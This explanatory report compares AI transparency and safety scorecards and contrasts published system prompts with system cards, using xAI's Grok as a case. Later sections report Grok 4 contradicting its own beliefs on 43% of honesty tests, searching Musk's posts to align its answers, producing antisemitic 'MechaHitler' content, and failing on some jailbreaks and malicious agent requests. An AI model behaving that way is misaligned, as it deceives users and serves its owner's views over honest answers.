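For the six reports it wrote itself, the team used only official sources, such as company websites, model cards and filings with regulators. It also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the same sources. The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator and read long PDF documents. On average, it found extra information for 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found for eight. It did best with policies scattered across a company's website and worst with training data and computing power, where the answer usually requires a close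 reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check everything it found. The team made all scoring decisions itself.

Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as the index, would agree a little over half the time, so 89.4% is good agreement, but the scoring still involves some judgement.

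Readers can check the scores because the team publishes the evidence for each one. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for describing how it acquires training data. The evidence is a passage from the Claude 4 system card that lists public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic earned only two of the other 11 points on data acquisition, most of which require more detail, such as the largest sources of each kind.

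Each company then had a week to respond initially to its scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Scores change by whole points, and an average of 9.71 is possible for seven companies but not for 13, so the figure probably covers only the companies that wrote their own reports. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points to 66. Without that gain, it would have scored 47, just ahead of Anthropic.

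### A worked example: five indicators on risk

Five of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks. Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned the point for each of three indicators, and the totals across all five show which companies earned the point for the other two.

| What the company must disclose | IBM | Anthropic, OpenAI | Writer | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered during development | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
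| The results of risk tests, at the time of release | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat those tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside bodies that evaluated the model before deployment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the second indicator, IBM's report includes its scores for seven kinds of harm on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. They range from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. The index scores only disclosure, so IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.3. The results are labelled Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.

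Google did not get this point, probably because it published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

IBM's results cover seven kinds of harm, none of them specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published results on biological weapons for their models in the index, and they earned the same single point as IBM. The indicator therefore does not distinguish a company that tests for catastrophic risks from one that tests only for everyday harms.

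The third indicator may favour companies whose tests are less dangerous to publish. IBM can safely release code and prompts for testing whether a model discriminates or leaks personal details, but a company has good reasons to keep the code and prompts for a weapons test private.

The fourth result is surprising because Anthropic and OpenAI are well known for giving outside testers early access. The notes accompanying the definition probably require companies to disclose more than the testers' names, perhaps also the terms on which they worked.

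### How little of the score depends on safety tests

Four of these five indicators concern tests of the model's risks. Two more concern whether the company reports how well the model's safeguards work in tests and whether outsiders can repeat those tests. Since these six are the only indicators out of 100 that cover safety testing, a company could publish nothing about it and still score 94.

The 13 companies earned 529 points in total, and only 15 of those, less than 3%, came from the six safety indicators. A broader count of safety indicators would include all ten on risks and safeguards, plus one on the thresholds at which a company considers a risk unacceptable. That makes 11, compared with 29 for training data and computing power. In the AI Transparency Atlas, by contrast, safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the score.

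The total score is least informative when two companies are open about different things. Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35, yet OpenAI earned seven of the ten points on risks and safeguards, while Writer earned four. Writer earned all nine points on computing power, where OpenAI earned none. Writer's high total is useful to someone worried about energy use or copyright, but the individual indicators are more useful to someone who wants to know how a company tests for dangerous abilities.

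Wan and colleagues set out to cover the whole supply chain of a model, so it makes sense that safety tests account for only a small share of the total score. But this makes the total a poor guide to the quality of a system card.

### The results

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, though the team had changed most of the indicators and scored a partly different set of companies. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten points on risks and safeguards each company earned.

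| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Research team | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company | 7 |
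| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Research team | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Research team | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Research team | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Research team | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Research team | 0 |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the published average.

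Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. They knew of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, one for its bug bounty and one for its policy on deleting users' data.

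The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) scored much higher than the rest, averaging 68. The seven companies with both a consumer app and a service for developers averaged about 30, and Meta and Midjourney, which the team classed as consumer companies, averaged 22.5. The company that thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for businesses selling to other businesses declined to take part, although such businesses scored highest on average.

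Wan and colleagues' explanation is that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it may want to know whether the training data was pirated or how the developer tested the model. Most consumers can do little with such details. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below Google.

Companies that let anyone download their models scored 50 on average, against about 35 for other companies. But this average depends heavily on the high scores of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models in the same way, and each scored 32 or less.

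Training data and computing power were the weakest areas for most companies. Wan and colleagues point to competition and to copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason to say little about their data. But IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, which the team takes as a sign that companies largely choose how transparent to be.

That conclusion is less certain for the largest developers. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer estimates $7 million to $8 million for its own. Neither company is a frontier AI developer as this report uses the term, and the details of a fairly cheap model are probably less useful to a rival. Google told the team that disclosing figures for computing power could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can survive answering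 almost every question, but not how much doing so would harm Google.

### Problems with the method

The team adds up the points, so every indicator has the same weight. Naming the company that supplies the computing power, which nine of the 13 companies did, counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. Topics with many indicators also have more influence. A company that will not name its sources of licensed data is unlikely to disclose what it paid for them, so one decision can lose it two points. Wan and colleagues do not argue for equal weights, but any set of weights would be open to dispute, and readers can apply their own because the team publishes every scoring decision. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI would share second place if only the indicators on risks and safeguards counted.

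Under a more unusual rule, a developer can now earn a point for information it doesn't have by saying so and naming the supplier that does. For example, a developer that trains its model on a rented cloud service may not know how much energy the training used. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can generally earn the point by being clear about the contract. Wan and colleagues adopted the rule partly in response to conversations with companies. It is fair to developers that cannot answer, and the public learns whom to ask next.

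However, a high score may then mean only that a company has explained why it cannot answer. Writer earned all five points for usage data, and IBM earned four. Yet the paper reports that no company gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model, and that both IBM and Writer say they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. The rule probably helps companies that sell to other businesses more than those that run their own chatbots, since the latter can hardly claim not to know how many people use them. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

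A company usually earns no points for an indicator it refuses to answer. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google explained at some length why it would not answer on computing power, but earned only one of the nine points on that subject, for disclosing that it uses its own machines.

The biggest difference in treatment is between companies that wrote their own reports, which averaged 54 points, and those that did not, which averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Companies that write a report can disclose facts that no outsider could have found, such as how they organise the staff who build the model, and companies that decline to write one may be more secretive anyway.

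The team tested the second reason with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something public, such as a change log or the model itself. Writing a report should make no difference to these indicators. The companies that wrote reports still scored about 30% higher on them, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5, but their total scores were more than twice as high. Both reasons therefore seem to matter, and a good part of the gap in total scores reflects the opportunity to answer the team's questions directly.

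Scoring only the companies that volunteered would have been more consistent, but it would have left out Anthropic, xAI and the two Chinese companies. The answers that earned the extra points also benefit the public, because they are published. Still, a score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the questionnaire. Almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the team's sample answers. Anthropic's fourth place is more impressive because it didn't write a report, though it did engage extensively with the team after seeing its first scores.

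The scores were also out of date when they appeared. The team used each company's flagship model as of May 2025 and published the results in December. By then xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 and issued a card for it, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Wan and colleagues say the edition took a year because of its complexity and their long exchanges with the companies. A faster schedule would have left them less time to correct errors. The delay matters less for company-wide policies, such as whistleblower protection, than for reports on a particular model. Google's score on risk tests, for instance, doesn't reflect the long safety report it has since published for Gemini 4 Argon.

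The researchers also disclose their ties to the industry. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, according to the paper, and a colleague independently reviewed his work. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with several of the rated companies, including Google and IBM, which ranked first. The researchers say these ties did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this by comparing IBM's published answers with the criteria for each point.

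## How the AI Safety Index and other scorecards grade companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company credit for disclosing a practice even if the practice is bad. Most other scorecards also judge the practice itself. The main example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts give nine companies letter grades for how responsibly they develop and release AI. The institute publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers evidence up to 3 June, before GPT-6 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

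### How the institute produces a grade

The institute chose the companies in April 2026, mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company continues to invest in advanced research.

The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

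| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
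| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | System prompts, behaviour specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, policy positions |

The institute's staff gather evidence for each indicator from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. In April they also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions (the published copy has 34). Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, internal use of new models and general safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their answers.

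The staff then compile grading sheets that record what each company does on each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant rules in the EU, several US states and China, so that reviewers do not mistake a difference in law for a difference in effort.

Seven reviewers grade the companies from these sheets. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer grades only the domains that suit their expertise and gives each company one letter per domain. The sheet describes roughly what each letter means, but there is no formula for weighting the indicators, so in Current Harms one reviewer could rely mostly on benchmark results while another gives more weight to lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain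 scores to get the overall score.

This approach lets an expert give a serious incident more weight than a missing watermark, which a simple count of points cannot do. It also makes the grades harder to check. The Stanford team published how often its two scorers agreed on each indicator, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers all thought a company mediocre or were split.

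The institute scores one indicator, the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy, item by item. It rates 29 items from 0 to 10 and gives a zero where it finds no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy but described one in the survey, and it averaged 5.6, close to Anthropic's 5.7. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing system works, though some may do so privately.

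### The grades, and how the averages work

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
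| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes away 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore average

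(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

which is lower than the published 2.66. The difference arises because each letter marks the bottom of a band. If the reviewers' grades for a domain average 2.6, the company gets a C+, because it has passed 2.3 but not reached 2.7. The overall score apparently uses the exact domain averages, so it keeps the fractions that the letters drop. All nine companies' overall scores are higher than the average of their letters, as one would expect under this rule.

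Under the same rule, 2.66 is a C+ even though it is only 0.04 short of a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D-.

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 below a C+. The results table in the institute's report lists a C, but one passage lists a C+. Suppose all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C. The domain score would rise by a seventh of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.024, which would probably be enough for a C+. If fewer reviewers graded the domain, each would have more influence. Small differences between overall scores therefore mean little, and the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's opinion.

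Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators in Existential Safety count as much as the ten in Information Sharing. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got their best grades in Information Sharing and their worst in Existential Safety. Mistral avoided an F only in Information Sharing. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to build AI that improves itself. One called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

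The Current Harms domain relies less than the others on what companies choose to publish, because four of its nine indicators are external tests of the models. Alibaba Cloud, for example, got an F for Risk Assessment, where it had published almost nothing for the reviewers to assess, but a C- for Current Harms, where its benchmark results were better than the reviewers expected. xAI got an F for Current Harms, partly because of reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children.

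### Where a system card counts

The institute considers system cards mostly under Risk Assessment. It expressly excludes them from one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, which covers how openly a company discusses extreme risks.

| Indicator | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| System prompts | Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs |
| Behaviour specification | Anthropic and OpenAI publish one |
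| Reporting to the G7 on safety practices | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part |
| EU code of practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta declined |
| Seoul commitments | All signed except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud |
| The institute's own survey | Five companies answered |
| Statement against superintelligence | Z.ai's chief executive signed; no other company's leaders did |
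| Reporting of serious incidents | OpenAI says no written policy requires it to notify an outside body |
| Public discussion of extreme risks | Anthropic's leaders often warn of them; Mistral's chief executive dismisses them |
| Positions on AI safety laws | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law; a trade group that includes Google and Meta opposed it |

Only the first two concern documents about how a product or model should behave, while the others mostly concern what a company has signed, how it reports problems and what it says in public. Google DeepMind got a B- although it publishes neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification. It had reported to the G7, signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, answered the survey and joined an industry agreement to share threat information.

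In Risk Assessment, the reviewers look at which dangers a company tested for, how it elicited the model's abilities and who else checked the results. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. The institute says OpenAI leads because it tested for a broader set of risks and worked with a variety of outside testers, but the lead is too small to give it a higher letter grade.

The reviewers found two weaknesses that all the leaders share. None had run human uplift trials, controlled experiments that compare what people can do with and without the AI's help, on the model in the index. And almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by a truly independent body. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish.

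A company can also lose marks here for a candid admission that could only have helped it on the Stanford index. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of outside testing related to its own internal use of a model, and it admitted that testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The reviewers criticised this, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before such use begins. The criticism is fair, since a dangerous model can do harm inside a company too. But a rival that did the same without disclosing it would have given the reviewers less to criticise.

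In its list of limitations, the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also cannot verify most of what the companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

### Does the institute reward agreement with its own views?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's web page for the index.

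Some of the indicators seem to reward agreement with the institute. One concerns the institute's own statement against superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company can reasonably refuse to sign it and still be open about its models. Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. The grading scale for Information Sharing reserves an A for companies that publicly campaign for stronger safety standards, while a neutral position on regulation fits the description of a C. A company that published everything but stayed out of politics could not get an A under a literal reading of this scale.

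The Future of Life Institute responds to such concerns mainly through its procedure. Outside reviewers assign the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave them. It says it selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and its summary says they volunteered their time. This procedure is a good answer to the suspicion that staff mark down companies they dislike, but a weaker one to the objection about outlook, because the institute chose both the reviewers and the indicators. OpenAI might also see a conflict of interest, even if the institute does not, in the role of one reviewer, Sneha Revanur. She runs Encode, an advocacy group whose lawyer publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

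Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, but it still got only a D for Information Sharing, the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The reviewers may have given these two indicators little weight, although Z.ai might have received a lower grade if it had done neither.

Readers can also estimate how scores would change if the institute dropped a whole domain. Multiplying the overall score by six gives the sum of the domain scores, and each letter grade shows the range that domain's score must fall in. Without Information Sharing, Anthropic would score about 2.5, OpenAI about 2.2, Google DeepMind just over 1.8 and Meta about 1.3. The ranking would stay the same, except possibly for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

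Dropping Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's own campaigns, would also leave the order of the top four companies unchanged, but it would raise Anthropic to about 2.9 (B-) and OpenAI to about 2.4 (C+). The institute's outlook seems to affect how harshly the leading companies are graded more than their order. Someone who thinks loss of control over AI is unlikely could ignore this domain and still learn something from the others.

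Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, even though customers can then add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is hard to do once customers have their own copy. But it doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades. For example, Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised when it signed the Seoul commitments, which it could do while still releasing downloadable models.

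The index may also disadvantage Chinese companies. Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern reporting to the G7, the EU's code and the Seoul summit, and the institute notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Chinese law already requires companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, which may give them less reason to make voluntary promises. The grading sheets explain this, but each reviewer has to decide how much allowance to make for it. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, which could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody felt safe to speak.

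### How SaferAI scores promises

SaferAI looks at only one document per company, the safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 companies that had published a framework as they promised in Seoul.

The assessment scores companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, which are identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each criterion is scored 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, one that it covers moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%, and only exemplary treatment gets 100%. The criteria have different weights within each area, but the four areas count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41%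 and 49% in the four areas, for an overall score of 34%.

That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The paper deliberately uses a demanding standard and says that low scores are natural in such a young field. It also calculates that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion, so most of the companies could improve a great deal without devising new commitments.

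Under this system, a company scores higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept a firm promise. Meta scored 75% for its description of the most risk it would accept because it listed specific catastrophes it aims to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

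None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. A company could meet this criterion by promising, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards would succeed. Every company scored zero on whether it had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which is one of the most useful promises a company could make to readers of system cards.

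A company can do well on one criterion and badly overall. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 10% overall but 90% on how often it tests its models, because it commits to testing them every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

System cards do not count towards these scores. In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI considered every public document, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because a system card records what a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to future actions. They also worried that large companies would have an unfair advantage because they publish more. The narrower scope makes the comparison more consistent, but a company with excellent test reports and a vague framework will get a low score.

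The study also gives credit for making a promise, whether or not the company keeps it. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but its system card for Grok 4 was late. A company can also earn points for setting a capability threshold that is far too high to be useful. The study acknowledges this. It publishes a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge individual judgements in a way the AI Safety Index does not allow.

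They disclose a conflict of interest in that SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Help from its examiners is a more likely explanation for this result than favouritism, but it also makes the score weaker evidence of G42's general approach to safety.

### AI Lab Watch and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

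AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, grades companies on what they are doing to prevent catastrophes, including their frameworks, their safety research and what they report about their models. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute says the scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025. That was before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their 2026 system cards and safety reports, so the scorecard is now mainly of historical interest for judging system cards.

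A company cannot earn many points just by writing a careful policy, which is a strength of Stein-Perlman's approach. However, the approach depends on one person's judgement and spare time. The AI Safety Index's staff reused part of the work, taking Stein-Perlman's list of each company's safety research and adding newer papers.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker relies on the start-up's own tests of released models and does not use the companies' documents. A company can improve its result only by changing the model or its safeguards, so the tracker comes closer than the other scorecards to measuring safety rather than disclosure. But it covers only behaviour that shows up in Gray Swan's tests, and it does not assess whether a company has a plan for a dangerous model, protects whistleblowers or tells the public what it found.

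### Why the raters disagree

The table compares five companies on the three scorecards that score all of them. The ranks are among these five only.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI study of frameworks | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
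| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last on all three scorecards, which is some evidence that these positions do not depend on one rater's method. But the scorecards are not independent. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for judging safety frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, though the Index's own reviewers decide the grades. All three also rely heavily on what the companies publish. If Anthropic described its practices more favourably than they deserve, all three could overrate it.

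Google ranks above OpenAI on the Stanford index but below it on the AI Safety Index because the Stanford index covers so much besides safety. OpenAI did better on the Stanford index's risk and safeguard indicators, but Google scored enough higher on the other 90 to finish ahead. The AI Safety Index leaves out most of those 90. OpenAI has the better grade in three of its domains (Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Governance), and the two companies have the same letter grade in the rest.

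Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but far lower on AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues say this is because they assessed only written commitments. Meta's framework described in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe and how the company would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later. Google DeepMind has also published much more safety research, which improves its results on the other two scorecards but doesn't affect its score in SaferAI's study.

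Scores also depend on when the assessment was done. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards are inadequate. The old version scored 50% on that criterion, among the highest marks any company received, so a new assessment might erase Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI. The AI Safety Index reviewers saw the new version, and one said Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still got the best grade in that domain, a B-.

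The sharpest disagreement outside the table is over DeepSeek. It finished just above Meta and well above xAI on the Stanford index, but it got an F on the AI Safety Index and finished below both. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and is fairly open about how it builds them, but it discloses little about risks and safeguards and has no published safety framework. Researchers studying how a model works may well find DeepSeek the most helpful of the three, though it publishes very little about whether its models would help a terrorist.

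xAI also does much better on one scorecard than on the others. It was level with Anthropic on the AI Transparency Atlas, which rewards detailed documentation. The AI Safety Index reviewers found what one of them called "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including the lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also saw nothing that tied xAI's capability thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. xAI can fill in most of the headings in a system card without having a rule for what to do when a test goes badly.

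## Publishing system prompts compared with documenting the model

A company can publish its system prompts, the instructions it gives its chatbot, without disclosing how it tested the model. In July 2025, xAI had published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, but its newest model, Grok 4, had no system card. OpenAI publishes system cards but not its system prompts, and Anthropic publishes both.

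### What a reader can learn from a prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a reader needs no technical training to understand it. Here is an invented example for a website that helps students with chemistry:

> You are Fern, a study helper for chemistry students aged 14 to 18. Search the web when a question concerns recent events, and name your sources. Always be honest. Refuse any request that shows clear intent to harm people. Do not give opinions on political parties.

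The prompt shows what the company wants from the model in this product today. If the company publishes every version, readers can also see what has changed. Without a published history, users might never notice if the line about political parties disappeared a month before an election.

For most safety questions, though, a system card is far more useful. The table compares Fern's prompt with the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a short system card that xAI published after releasing the model.

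| Question | Fern's prompt | Grok 4's card |
|---|---|---|
| What has the company told the model to do, and has that changed? | The exact words for this product, and the changes if the company publishes every version | A summary of the rules on refusals and a link to the published prompts |
| How did the company train the model? | No information | A paragraph on the kinds of data and training |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | No information | 60% on text questions about virology laboratory problems, against 22% for human experts |
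| How often do the safeguards fail? | No information | Grok answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks, but 14% of malicious requests to act as an agent |
| How does the model behave through the developer interface? | No information | Results for the interface on every test, and for the website on some |

Other companies' software uses a model through the developer interface, or API. Those companies usually write their own system prompts, so Fern's prompt gives no information about other products built on the same model.

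Fern's prompt includes an instruction to be honest, and xAI gave Grok 4 a similar one. xAI says the instruction reduced lying, which it measured with 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, asked separately what it believed, and compared the answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions, apparently with the instruction in place. Someone who read only the prompt would probably expect a much lower figure.

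Changes to the system prompt can also make a card's results outdated. xAI found that Grok 4 refused many more harmful requests when the system prompt included the rules on refusals. If xAI later weakened those rules, the published refusal rates might no longer apply. The card gives no scores without the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the rates would change.

### How xAI came to publish Grok's prompts

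In February 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok briefly censored answers about disinformation spread by Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without authorisation. In May, after another unauthorised change, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as real. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI apologised, undid the change, published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promised to update them regularly.

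Publishing the prompts was a sensible response to secret edits, and the repository was fairly broad. The Future of Life Institute recorded that by November 2025 it held prompts for Grok on its own website and on X, for the bot that replies to posts on X, and for the feature that explains posts. It also included text that xAI inserts before API requests.

In early July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In *13 posts tagged “xai”*, a collection of his blog posts on AI, Simon Willison looked for the cause in the published prompts. His best guess was a pair of instructions that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

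Two days later he had to revise this. Grok's own account of the failure blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was nowhere in the published history. The repository had led a careful reader to the wrong lines, or at least to different lines from the ones Grok blamed. An incomplete record of prompts can be worse than none, because people who find a plausible explanation in it may stop looking.

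Even the full prompt would have explained only part of the failure. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to a system prompt could not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. If a prompt edit triggered Grok's behaviour, the model must have been unusually sensitive to such changes. A system card could have reported tests for this weakness, such as how the model behaved under a range of provocative prompts.

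### Grok 4's missing card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the same week as the antisemitic posts, without a system card. Users soon found that when they asked about a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI explained that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

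This time the repository worked as intended. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could read the new wording on GitHub and check when xAI had added it. They could also see a second change, made after reports that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. This change told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. But xAI published no test results with the instructions, so readers could not tell how well either one worked.

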